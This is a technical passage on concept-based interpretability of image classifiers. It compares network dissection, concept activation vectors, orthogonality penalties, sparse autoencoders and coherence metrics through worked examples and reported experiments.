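Bau and colleagues checked the labels of units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. In its fifth layer, people had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71% of these units and a label written by a person for 91%. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. For one unit in the fourth layer, the automatic label was "crosswalk", while people had written "horizontal lines". A unit that responds to horizontal lines will also mark crosswalks, so good overlap with a concept doesn't show that the unit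 responds to that concept alone.

In the same study, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than other directions in latent space by applying a random rotation to the 256 axes of the fifth layer. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer holds the same information, since the head can rotate it back. For a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the later layers of an AlexNet on the original and rotated activations, and accuracy was 51.9% and 51.7% respectively. Ordinary training therefore seems to put some concepts on single units, although nothing in its objective requires this, and whether it has happened can't be inferred from accuracy.

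The comparison used random axes, so a direction fitted to a concept might still match it better than any unit does. Unit labels can also become wrong after retraining. Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, and only 139 of 256 units kept their concept. One unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. An engineer would have to repeat the test after every update.

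### Two ways to fit a direction

If no unit matches *octagonal*, the engineer can fit a concept activation vector (CAV). *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the original method, by Kim and colleagues, as training a linear classifier to distinguish the activations of examples of the concept from those of non-examples. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary.

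Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this vector a filter and argue that it often points the wrong way. Let $t_i$ be the concept label of picture $i$ and $z_i$ its activations. A filter predicts the label from the activations, for example by choosing $h$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \left(t_i - h^\top z_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert^2.$$

Their alternative, the Pattern-CAV, predicts the activations from the label. It minimises

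$$\sum_i \lVert z_i - t_i h - b\rVert^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}.$$

For a yes-or-no label, this vector points from the average activation of the non-examples to the average activation of the examples.

The Pattern-CAV and the filter can point in different directions. Suppose that a layer has two units with activations $z = (t+d,\ d)$, where $t$ is 1 for octagonal signs and −1 for others, and $d$ is the darkness of the picture, which is unrelated to shape. Changing the shape moves the activations along (1, 0), and the Pattern-CAV is exactly (1, 0) because darkness averages out. With a negligible $\lambda$, the filter points along (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first gives $t$ without error. The filter is therefore 45 degrees away from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

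The two vectors therefore suit different tasks. The filter is better for detecting octagons, because the Pattern-CAV's reading, $t+d$, varies with the light. Pahde and colleagues also recommend the filter for detection. But the filter can mislead when it is used to change a concept or test the head's response to it. For example, a head that uses only the second unit ignores shape, but its output still changes when the activations move along the filter's direction, (1, −1). *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) also estimates separate directions for encoding and decoding a concept.

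Pahde and colleagues tested the Pattern-CAV on real networks by making pairs of pictures with and without a concept and taking the difference in activations as the true direction. The concepts were a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, increased brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts in FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds. The Pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction than the filters in all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, though the filters were better at separating examples from non-examples.

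They also used the directions to correct classifiers that had learned the timestamp as a shortcut, retraining them with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to movement along the CAV. Before correction, an attribution method, which divides the credit for a decision among the pixels, assigned 62% of the credit in VGG16 to the timestamp. After correction, the share was 26% with the Pattern-CAV and between 54% and 60% with four kinds of filter. The results for ResNet18 were less clear. With the Pattern-CAV, accuracy on pictures with timestamps rose from 54% to 73%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%, and the timestamp's share of the credit barely changed.

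### Two labels that often occur together

Both kinds of CAV treat one concept at a time, which causes problems when labels are correlated. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 pictures of signs.

| | Octagonal | Not octagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 350 | 150 |
| Not red | 150 | 350 |

Let $t_1$ be 1 for red signs and −1 for others, and $t_2$ be 1 for octagonal signs and −1 for others. The two labels agree on 700 pictures and differ on 300, so their correlation is 0.4. Now suppose that the network separates the concepts perfectly and gives each its own unit:

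$$z = t_1 e_1 + t_2 e_2, \qquad e_1=(1,0),\quad e_2=(0,1).$$

Among the 500 red signs, $t_2$ averages $(350-150)/500 = 0.4$, and among the others it averages −0.4. The Pattern-CAV for *red* is therefore (1, 0.4). By the same calculation, the one for *octagonal* is (0.4, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\frac{1\cdot 0.4 + 0.4\cdot 1}{1^2+0.4^2} = \frac{0.8}{1.16} \approx 0.69,$$

although the true directions are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. An engineer who looked only at the cosine would conclude that the network had entangled the concepts. In fact, the overlap comes entirely from the choice of pictures, and it would disappear on a set with 250 pictures in each cell.

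Regressing the activations on both labels at once removes the overlap without new pictures. The engineer looks for $h_1$ and $h_2$ such that $t_1h_1+t_2h_2$ comes as close as possible to $z$. The solution is the matrix of separately fitted vectors times the inverse of the correlation matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix}h_1 & h_2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.4\\0.4&1\end{pmatrix}\cdot\frac{1}{0.84}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.4\\-0.4&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

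The columns are $e_1$ and $e_2$. The regression works because the data contain red signs that aren't octagonal and octagons that aren't red. As these become rarer, the estimate becomes less certain. Compared with uncorrelated labels, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the variance of the estimated directions by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 1.2 at 0.4 and 25 at 0.98. At a correlation of 1, joint regression fails just as whitening does, because the matrix has no inverse.

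Joint regression also corrects only for labelled factors. If the octagonal signs are more often dark and nobody has labelled *low light*, the direction for *octagonal* will still contain some darkness. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that it affects every method that examines one concept at a time. They trained a VGG16 to recognise skin cancer from pictures without a certain microscope artefact, so the classifier couldn't have learned to use it. They then examined the classifier with pictures in which the artefact accompanied melanoma more and more often. A linear probe assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance of 18 labels, and this share rose as the correlation between the artefact and melanoma increased.

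Their method, ICON, analyses all the labels together and gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers. It divides the variance of the activations among the labels and reports how much is left unexplained. Where two labels explain the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one with the larger weight. This reduces false alarms, but it can't reveal which of two perfectly correlated concepts the network represents. In simulations, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled pictures. A standard estimate from joint regression needed about 5,000 to reach the same error in the layer before the output. Joint regression may therefore need many labelled pictures when the list of concepts is long.

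Fitting concepts separately remains common. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, computes a concept's CAV as the average activation of cut-out image regions showing that concept minus the average for regions showing other concepts. Using other concepts as non-examples can itself make the CAVs overlap. Suppose three concepts have directions at right angles, and each region shows exactly one of them. The first two CAVs are then (1, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1, −0.5), with a cosine of −0.5, so the concepts appear to oppose each other.

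When a dataset contains every combination of the factors, this structure can help to refine the concept directions. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) fits one vector for each combination of $N$ colours and $N$ shapes, such as "red square". If colour and shape simply add up, the differences between these $N^2$ vectors span only $N-1$ dimensions for colour and $N-1$ for shape. The method therefore keeps only the $2N-2$ strongest components. With three colours and three shapes, it reduces nine vectors to four dimensions.

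### A penalty on overlapping directions

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, take a different approach to correlated labels. They fit all the Pattern-CAVs together and penalise any pair that isn't at right angles. If the rows of $C$ are the $n$ CAVs, scaled to length 1, then $CC^\top$ is the table of cosines between them. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CAV} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2,$$

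where $\mathcal{L}_{CAV}$ is the Pattern-CAV objective and the second term adds up the squared differences between the table and the identity matrix. The two separately fitted vectors in the worked example have a penalty of $2\cdot 0.69^2 \approx 0.95$. A sufficiently large $\alpha$ turns each by about 22 degrees, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which happen to be the true directions.

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. When $\alpha$ is 0, the method returns the ordinary Pattern-CAVs. When it is extremely large, Erogullari and colleagues expect more or less random directions at right angles to each other. They propose a second weight, $\beta$, which multiplies the entries for selected pairs of concepts before squaring, so $\beta = 100$ makes the overlap of those pairs count 10,000 times as much. An engineer could use it to push *red* and *octagonal* apart while barely changing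 other pairs.

To track progress, they define the orthogonality of a concept as

$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left|\cos(c_i,c_j)\right|,$$

which is 1 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others. They also measure how well each direction separates examples from non-examples, using the AUC, as a stand-in for whether the direction is correct.

The experiments used two datasets and two networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, with CAVs from the last convolutional layer. CelebA contains celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, and the classifiers had to recognise blond hair. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar CAVs when fitted separately. The second dataset was a version of FunnyBirds with 50 classes, in which Erogullari and colleagues made beak type correlate with tail type. Each type of beak had a 70% chance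 of appearing with one particular tail and a 15% chance of appearing with each of the other two.

After 300 rounds of training, the directions were at or close to right angles to each other in all four combinations of dataset and network. In most of them, the average AUC rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. Erogullari and colleagues suggest that the initial rise comes from fitting the concepts jointly.

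The averages don't show how much the effect varied between concepts. For VGG16 on CelebA, the AUC rose most for "pale skin", fell most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". When $\alpha$ was varied from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, values between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave both near-perfect orthogonality and a good AUC, while larger values sharply reduced the AUC.

### Adding a necktie and deleting a timestamp

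Erogullari and colleagues also used the directions to edit activations. In one experiment, they encoded photographs with a diffusion autoencoder, which can turn edited activations back into pictures, and edited the activations to add a necktie. The separately fitted direction added neckties but also moustaches and eyeglasses. The orthogonalised direction added the necktie with much less change to other attributes. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often either direction had side effects.

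Erogullari and colleagues put a timestamp on 40% of the CelebA pictures of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier could learn it as a shortcut for blond hair. They also added a white box to half the pictures with a timestamp and to 10% of those without one, which made the box a second concept correlated with the timestamp. They then trained a VGG16 and tried to remove the shortcut by subtracting the activations' component along the timestamp direction.

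They tested the classifier on clean pictures, without timestamps or boxes, and on altered pictures, which all had a timestamp. Without correction, it was much less accurate on the altered pictures. Subtracting the separately fitted direction raised accuracy only slightly on the altered pictures and lowered it considerably on the clean ones. Subtracting the orthogonalised direction gave good accuracy on both. An attribution method also located the timestamp more precisely with the orthogonalised direction.

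The worked example suggests why the separately fitted direction failed on both sets. Let $t_1$ now stand for the timestamp and $t_2$ for blond hair, again with a correlation of 0.4. Removing the component along (1, 0.4) leaves only the component at right angles to it, which is

$$\frac{-0.4\,t_1 + t_2}{\sqrt{1.16}} \approx 0.93\,t_2 - 0.37\,t_1.$$

The blond-hair signal is weaker than before, and the timestamp still affects the result, but now in the opposite direction. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves $t_2$ alone.

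This experiment is stronger evidence than the orthogonality scores because it measures what the classifier does. But it covers one network with one artificial shortcut, and the only other CAVs in the comparison were fitted separately. In the worked example, joint regression would have found the same direction as the penalty. The result therefore supports correcting for correlated labels, but it doesn't show that directions must be at right angles.

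In a broader comparison, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several ways of removing shortcuts, including two that use CAVs, on problems with little data and very strong correlations. The most consistent method generates altered pictures and adds them to the training data. They also found that pictures without the usual combination of class and shortcut were often too rare in the validation data for reliable tuning. An engineer choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would probably face the same shortage.

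### Correct directions that are not at right angles

High orthogonality scores are weak evidence that the directions are correct, because they measure what the penalty optimises. Random directions also score highly. In a latent space with 512 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(512\,\pi)} \approx 0.035$, so forty random directions would score about 0.965 without representing any concept.

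The AUC rules out random directions but can miss smaller errors. In the worked example, both (1, 0) and (1, 0.4) separate red signs from the others perfectly, so both have an AUC of 1. In an earlier study, Pahde and colleagues also found that filters had a higher AUC than Pattern-CAVs, even though the filters were further from the true direction. Three of Erogullari's co-authors took part in that study.

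A more basic problem arises if the network's true directions aren't at right angles. Suppose that *red* has the direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and *octagonal* has $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with a cosine of 0.6, and that the labels are uncorrelated. Separate Pattern-CAVs then recover both directions exactly. A strong orthogonality penalty turns each of them by about 18 degrees, to

$$c_1 = (0.95,\,-0.32), \qquad c_2 = (0.32,\,0.95).$$

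The orthogonality score rises from 0.4 to 1 and the AUC stays at 1, although both directions are now wrong. The error matters for editing, since

$$c_1 \approx 1.19\,d_1 - 0.40\,d_2.$$

Moving along the new direction for *red* therefore also makes the sign less octagonal. The table compares the vectors the three methods assign to *red* in the two examples, assuming a strong penalty.

| True directions | Labels | Separate fits | With penalty | Joint regression |
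|---|---|---|---|---|
| At right angles | Correlation 0.4 | (1, 0.4) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine 0.6 | Uncorrelated | (1, 0) | (0.95, −0.32) | (1, 0) |

Joint regression is correct in both rows because it assumes nothing about the angle, but it does assume that the concepts' effects are additive. If the network has a unit that responds only to red octagons, no pair of directions fully describes the activations.

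Erogullari and colleagues point out that a layer usually has far more units than there are labelled concepts, so the concepts' directions could all be at right angles. But they need not be, particularly if the network represents many more concepts than anyone has labelled. *From Stories to Features* (2026) estimated directions for 1,036 concepts in language models and found that related concepts had much more similar directions than a typical pair. Some of this similarity could come from concepts occurring together in the stories used to estimate the directions, and image classifiers may differ from language models. Rane and colleagues, who include two of Erogullari's co-authors, describe forcing directions to be orthogonal as a fix for one symptom of examining concepts one at a time.

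An engineer can measure the angle between two concepts' directions instead of assuming it, using pairs of pictures as Pahde and colleagues did. A drawing program can produce the same sign in red and in blue, or as an octagon and as a circle, with everything else unchanged. The average difference in activations for each kind of change estimates that concept's true direction, and the cosine between the two averages shows whether a penalty would help or harm. If, in the individual pairs, changing the colour moves the activations one way for octagons and another way for circles, *red* has no single direction in that layer, and neither a penalty nor a regression can supply one.

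## Separating concepts without labels

Fitting a direction requires labelled pictures, so it can't reveal a factor that nobody labelled, such as the darkness that led to the jack-o'-lantern error. Unsupervised methods first look for recurring patterns in the activations, and people or other models then name the patterns.

### Activations as sums of a few directions

Most of these methods approximate a picture's activation vector $z$ by a weighted sum,

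$$z \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_m d_m,$$

where the directions $d_1,\dots,d_m$ are the same for every picture and the weights $a_1,\dots,a_m$ vary. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary. To name a direction, an engineer looks at the pictures in which its weight is largest. If they all show octagonal signs, the name is *octagonal*, at least provisionally.

Matrix factorisation stacks the activation vectors of many pictures into a matrix $Z$, one row per picture, and looks for a matrix of weights $A$ and a dictionary of directions $D$ such that $Z \approx AD$. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF) allows any directions but no negative weights, so a picture can't contain a negative amount of a pattern. Principal component analysis keeps the directions at right angles, so it can't find more of them than the layer has units. This is a problem if the network stores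 more concepts than that, as the superposition hypothesis holds. Sparse autoencoders usually have many more directions than the layer has units, but use only a few of them for any one picture.

### One stop sign through a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that engineers train on the activations of a frozen model. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, set out the equations of the common TopK version:

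$$\pi = W_e(z-b_d)+b_e, \qquad a = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi)\big), \qquad \hat z = W_d\,a + b_d.$$

The encoder $W_e$ computes one reading for each direction in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative readings with 0, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to 0. The decoder $W_d$, whose columns are the dictionary directions, adds up these directions, weighted by the remaining readings, to give the reconstruction $\hat z$. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. Training minimises the average reconstruction loss $\lVert z-\hat z\rVert^2$. The expansion factor is the number of entries in $a$, here called dictionary units, divided by the number of units in the layer.

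Suppose a layer has two units, one for *red* and one for *octagonal*, and a stop sign with a partly hidden edge gives $z = (1,\ 0.8)$. The autoencoder has an expansion factor of 2, $k = 1$, and no offsets, and its encoder and decoder use the same four directions.

| Direction | Encoder reading | After ReLU | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
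| (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is $1.27\cdot(0.71,\ 0.71) = (0.9,\ 0.9)$, with a loss of $0.1^2+0.1^2 = 0.02$. Keeping only the *red* direction would have given a loss of 0.64.

The layer had already separated the two concepts, but the code now contains a single dictionary unit for red octagons. Training will tend to produce such a unit if most octagons are red, because the unit reconstructs red octagons with one direction instead of two. Setting $k = 2$ doesn't rule out such a unit. If every octagon in the data is at least as red as it is octagonal, the directions for *red* and *octagonal* reconstruct every picture exactly, and so do the directions for *red* and "red octagon". This is an example of the general result that unlabelled data don't determine a separation without further assumptions.

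*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists this merging of concepts that occur together as one of three known failures. The second is splitting, where several dictionary units share one concept, such as one unit for octagons in bright light and another for octagons in the dark. The third is absorption, where a general unit doesn't respond to some examples of its concept and more specialised units respond to them instead. A unit for *red*, for example, might respond to every red sign except stop signs.

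Other versions limit the weights differently. The original version penalises their sum, which shrinks all of them and leaves some dictionary units permanently inactive. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of pictures, so a complicated picture can use more directions than a simple one. A Matryoshka autoencoder learns nested dictionaries.

### Naming thousands of dictionary units

A dictionary can have more than 100,000 units, too many for people to name by hand. In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) used a large vision-language model to name them. They examined 5,000 units of an autoencoder attached to a model that answers questions about pictures. For each unit, they gave the naming model the five pictures with the highest average activation, with the parts that hadn't activated the unit blacked out, and each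 picture's question and answer.

They then used CLIP to compare each set of pictures with all the proposed names. CLIP ranked the name proposed for that set first in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for an earlier method that showed the naming model only the pictures. Part of the gain may come from having fewer names to choose from, since the new method produced 470 visual names and 132 that applied to both pictures and text, while the earlier one produced 1,391 visual names.

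With a vision-language model such as CLIP, an engineer can also name a direction by finding the word whose text vector is closest to it. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) does this with CEDAR, which adds no dimensions. Like concept whitening, CEDAR rotates the latent space, but it chooses the rotation without labelled examples. It looks for axes on which the 10 or so largest coordinates of each picture's vector reconstruct the whole vector as well as possible.

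Kubaty and colleagues argue that a poor choice of axes explains much of the apparent entanglement in such models, and that a larger dictionary is unnecessary. Their results support this only in part. When each method was allowed to lose a quarter of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, CEDAR needed an average of 11.5 active coordinates per picture, compared with 7.0 for a TopK autoencoder with eight times as many dimensions and 4.2 for a BatchTopK one. With 35% of the variance lost, CEDAR needed 2.7, about the same as TopK. In a small study with 23 people and eight pictures, participants preferred CEDAR's concept lists to those of a Matryoshka autoencoder.

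A third option is to choose the words first. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) presents GRACE, which writes a picture's vector as a weighted combination of text vectors for a fixed vocabulary. The directions therefore have names from the start, but a pattern that no word in the vocabulary describes can't get its own direction. Replacing CLIP's image vectors with these reconstructions lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 61.9% to 48.0%. One part of GRACE's training loss uses category labels, so the method isn't entirely free of labels.

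### Splitting a unit without changing the output

A classifier that runs on reconstructed activations is no longer quite the classifier under assessment. DUNE, the method of Bağcı and colleagues, avoids this by splitting the weights that lead into a unit. Suppose a unit computes $2q_1+3q_2+q_3$ from three units in the previous layer, where $q_1$ is large for red signs, $q_2$ for brick walls and $q_3$ for both. DUNE collects the image regions that activate the unit most and records how much each term contributes in each region. It then groups regions with similar contributions. In this example, it would find two groups and split the unit into

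$$(2q_1+0.5\,q_3) \quad\text{and}\quad (3q_2+0.5\,q_3).$$

The two subunits always add up to the original activation. The grouping algorithm determines the number of subunits. If no group clearly dominates a weight, the weight is divided equally.

In the last layer of DINOv2, accuracy was 84.3% both before and after the split, compared with 82.2% with a TopK autoencoder and 78.3% with Semi-NMF. Bağcı and colleagues also measured the average similarity of the 100 images that most activate each unit. On a scale from 0 to 100, it was 36 for the original units, 48 for the TopK autoencoder and 65 for DUNE. However, DUNE came second to Semi-NMF when three vision-language models judged pairs of image grids for coherence.

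Accuracy is unchanged because the head still receives the sum of the subunits, which would be true even if the weights were divided at random. The similarity scores are better evidence that the subunits correspond to concepts, because random splits scored much worse. But DUNE separates the concepts only for the analyst, so the classifier will still confuse any signs it confused before the split.

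### Penalties on the directions left out

TopK sets the smaller readings to 0 after the encoder has computed them, so training does not push the encoder to keep them small. Jacquier and colleagues add a penalty on these discarded readings, but only for dictionary units that TopK selects for at least one picture in the batch. They separately tested a second penalty, the sum of the readings divided by their Euclidean length. Minimising this ratio concentrates the code on fewer dictionary units without shrinking it overall.

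They trained autoencoders with 8,192 dictionary units on three vision models and two datasets, with $k$ set to 32, 64 and 128. The table shows the penalty on discarded readings for ImageNet and $k = 32$. Coherence is the MonoSemanticity Score, explained below. Class purity is the share of pictures activating a dictionary unit that belong to the most common class among them.

| Vision model | Variance explained | Coherence | Class purity |
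|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 77.5% → 77.4% | 0.498 → 0.526 | 0.220 → 0.278 |
| SigLIP2 | 77.4% → 77.4% | 0.586 → 0.594 | 0.285 → 0.310 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 77.6% → 78.0% | 0.346 → 0.474 | 0.244 → 0.384 |

The penalty made the dictionary units more coherent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty's strength to maximise coherence on separate validation data, so the gain in class purity is more independent evidence than the gain in coherence.

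Neither measure favors the dictionary units that would be needed for a safety requirement. If ten classes of sign are red and equally common, a perfect detector for *red* has a class purity of 0.1, while a detector for stop signs can reach 1. In the hand-worked example, the penalty would apply to the discarded readings of 1 for *red* and 0.8 for *octagonal*, so both detectors would respond less to a stop sign.

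### Two scores for coherence

The MonoSemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures whether the pictures that activate a dictionary unit resemble each other. A separate vision model turns each picture $i$ into a vector $e_i$, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the activations $w_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \cos(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j}.$$

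Suppose two stop signs each have activation 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and a fire engine has activation 0.5 and a cosine of 0.2 with each stop sign. The score is $(0.8+0.1+0.1)/2 = 0.5$.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on which model supplies the vectors. The average cosine between two arbitrary pictures is 0.52 in CLIP but only 0.07 in DINOv3, so CLIP gives higher scores to the same dictionary units. The paper's alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs no separate model because it compares pictures by which dictionary units they activate. In the version they tested, the similarity of two pictures is the number of dictionary units active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. If two stop signs have four active dictionary units each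 and share three of them, their similarity is 3/5. A dictionary unit's score is the average similarity over pairs of pictures that activate it.

The two scores often agree, but not reliably. Across 18 autoencoders for each vision model, the rank correlation between the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. For example, one dictionary unit responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food, while another responded to islands and musical instruments. The first had a lower Tversky score (0.05 versus 0.12) but a higher MonoSemanticity Score.

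To test which score better reflects how much a classifier uses the dictionary units, Filus and Pokuciński trained a linear classifier on each autoencoder's code, set the most important units for a class to 0, and recorded how much accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy fell more for autoencoders with higher average scores. For CLIP, with four dictionary units removed, the correlation was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity Score. For DINOv3, the correlation was slightly higher for the MonoSemanticity Score. Differences in $k$ may explain part of both correlations, because autoencoders with $k = 10$ tended to have high scores, and removing one of ten active units naturally lowers accuracy more than removing one of 64.

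Both scores can also be low for a dictionary unit that responds to the right concept. Suppose an engineer has crossed the factors as recommended, so that octagons appear in every colour, light and setting, and the code has one active dictionary unit for each of these four factors. Two pictures of octagons that differ in everything else then share one of the seven dictionary units active in either picture, a similarity of 0.14. A dictionary unit that responds to stop signs on suburban streets at noon would score much higher, because its pictures also share colour, light and setting. A high score therefore means that a dictionary unit responds to something consistent, but labels are needed to check whether that is the concept named in a requirement.

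### Checking against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder, with between 128 and 4,096 dictionary units, on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. They did use labels, which were 312 bird attributes and the object categories of MS COCO. For every attribute, they used the F1 score to look for dictionary units that were active in the pictures with the attribute and inactive in the others.

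Because a concept may be split across several dictionary units, Klotz and colleagues allow up to three units per attribute and count the attribute as detected if any of them is active. If 100 pictures show octagons and one unit is active in 45 of these, all bright, and in no other picture, its F1 score is $2\cdot45/(45+100) = 0.62$. Adding a second unit that is active only in 45 pictures of dark octagons raises the score to $2\cdot90/(90+100) = 0.95$. The search adds one unit at a time, choosing the one that best covers the pictures still missing, and stops when the score no longer rises. Klotz and colleagues then subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder, because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance.

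Dictionary units that match an attribute well may still be responding to something that merely accompanies it. To test for this, they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one, and removed failed edits by hand. The matched units should switch on when the attribute appears and off when it disappears. On the bird pictures, the score is 2 for a perfect response and 0 if the units don't respond systematically.

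In the evaluation, matching an attribute to several dictionary units always worked better than matching it to one, so concepts seem to be split across units. All the autoencoders scored well below a linear probe trained on the same vectors, so many annotated attributes were readable from the vectors even though no dictionary units matched them well. A better match also didn't guarantee a better response to edits. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird vectors, the match improved up to 2,048 dictionary units, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

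They also ran the label-free MonoSemanticity Score on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. The score averaged over all dictionary units was nearly the same in every case, whereas the response to edits dropped almost to 0 for the untrained autoencoder and the random activations. The score is meant to rate individual units, so averaging it isn't quite a fair test. But the result does mean that a high average score isn't evidence that an autoencoder has found any concepts.

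### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Unsupervised methods are most useful to an assurer for raising suspicions about what a model relies on. Peirone and colleagues looked at the words with the largest average weights for several ImageNet classes. For "rickshaw", the top word was "tokyo", and "flower delivery" also ranked high. For "volcano", the list included "chile" and "indonesia". An engineer working from the definition of a rickshaw would probably not have listed Tokyo as a concept. These lists don't show that CLIP relies on location to recognise a rickshaw, because the study didn't test how changing the location affects the classification.

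For a sign classifier, an engineer could list the dictionary units that are most active for each class and look for ones whose pictures show something irrelevant, such as a kerb. The engineer could then subtract that unit's part of the activation, $a_j d_j$, from the original vector and pass the result to the head to see whether the output depends on it. The original vector is a better starting point than the reconstruction, which has errors of its own. However, a single direction can combine several concepts. In the hand-worked example, subtracting the "red octagon" part removes colour and shape together, leaving $(0.1,\ -0.1)$, so a change in the output wouldn't show which of them the head had used. To confirm the kerb shortcut, the engineer would then need to test the classifier on edited photographs of signs with and without the kerb.

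Finding nothing suspicious proves much less, because a shortcut may be spread over many dictionary units, merged with a legitimate concept, or contained in the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses. A missing *octagonal* unit also doesn't show that the classifier ignores shape, since Klotz and colleagues found many attributes that their probes could read better than any matched dictionary units. For a concept that appears in a requirement, the engineer needs labels and one of the methods for fitting a direction to them.

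### Training the autoencoder again

A name given to a dictionary unit is valid only for one trained autoencoder. Bağcı and colleagues measured how much the learned directions change when training uses a different random seed but the same DINOv2 activations and settings. They paired the directions from two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. A score of 100% means both runs found the same directions.

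| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 100% |
| Archetypal autoencoder (designed for stability) | 87% |
| TopK autoencoder | 81% |
| Semi-NMF | 77% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 59% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 51% |
| Original autoencoder with a penalty on the sum | 13% |

By a rough calculation, unrelated random directions would also score about 13%, because some pairs among thousands of candidates are close by chance. The original autoencoder therefore found almost no direction twice. TopK's average of 81% could mean either that four fifths of the directions reappeared exactly or that all of them shifted by about 36 degrees. DUNE scored 92%, but it has no random starting point, so its score only measures how consistent its grouping step is on identical inputs.

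Directions can be stable without being meaningful. Principal component analysis always gives the same directions, but they had a lower coherence score than DINOv2's original units. The comparison also kept the vision model and the data fixed, so it didn't test whether directions stay stable when either changes. Retraining the classifier can make the names of dictionary units wrong, as it can for single units, so an engineer who cites a dictionary unit as evidence should store the autoencoder together with the classifier.

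## Separating the conditions of the image

Most of the directions and dictionary units described so far represent concepts. Input conditions are harder because an engineer has two conflicting goals. Concept scores should not change with the conditions, so that a stop sign gets the same *octagonal* score at noon and at dusk. But the conditions should remain readable, so that a monitor (a program that runs alongside the classifier and checks its inputs) can raise an alarm when the car leaves its ODD.

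### One representation for the head and the monitor

Suppose a representation contains only the scores for *red* and *octagonal*, and a stop sign gives (1, 1) at noon, at dusk and at midnight. The head can classify the sign from these scores, but a monitor can't use them to distinguish midnight from noon. With a third unit for darkness, the three images give (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 1, 1). The head can then use the first two numbers, and the monitor can use the third. A separate darkness unit also lets engineers prove properties for each lighting scenario, as a later section explains.

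Sharing a representation across conditions can improve performance. *LiDSeg* (2026) studied networks that assign a class to every pixel of a driving scene. A network with one encoder for all conditions beat models specialised in a single condition by up to 12.0 points on night scenes, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. But fog, rain and snow influenced its training more than night did, so good average results don't guarantee equal robustness to each condition.

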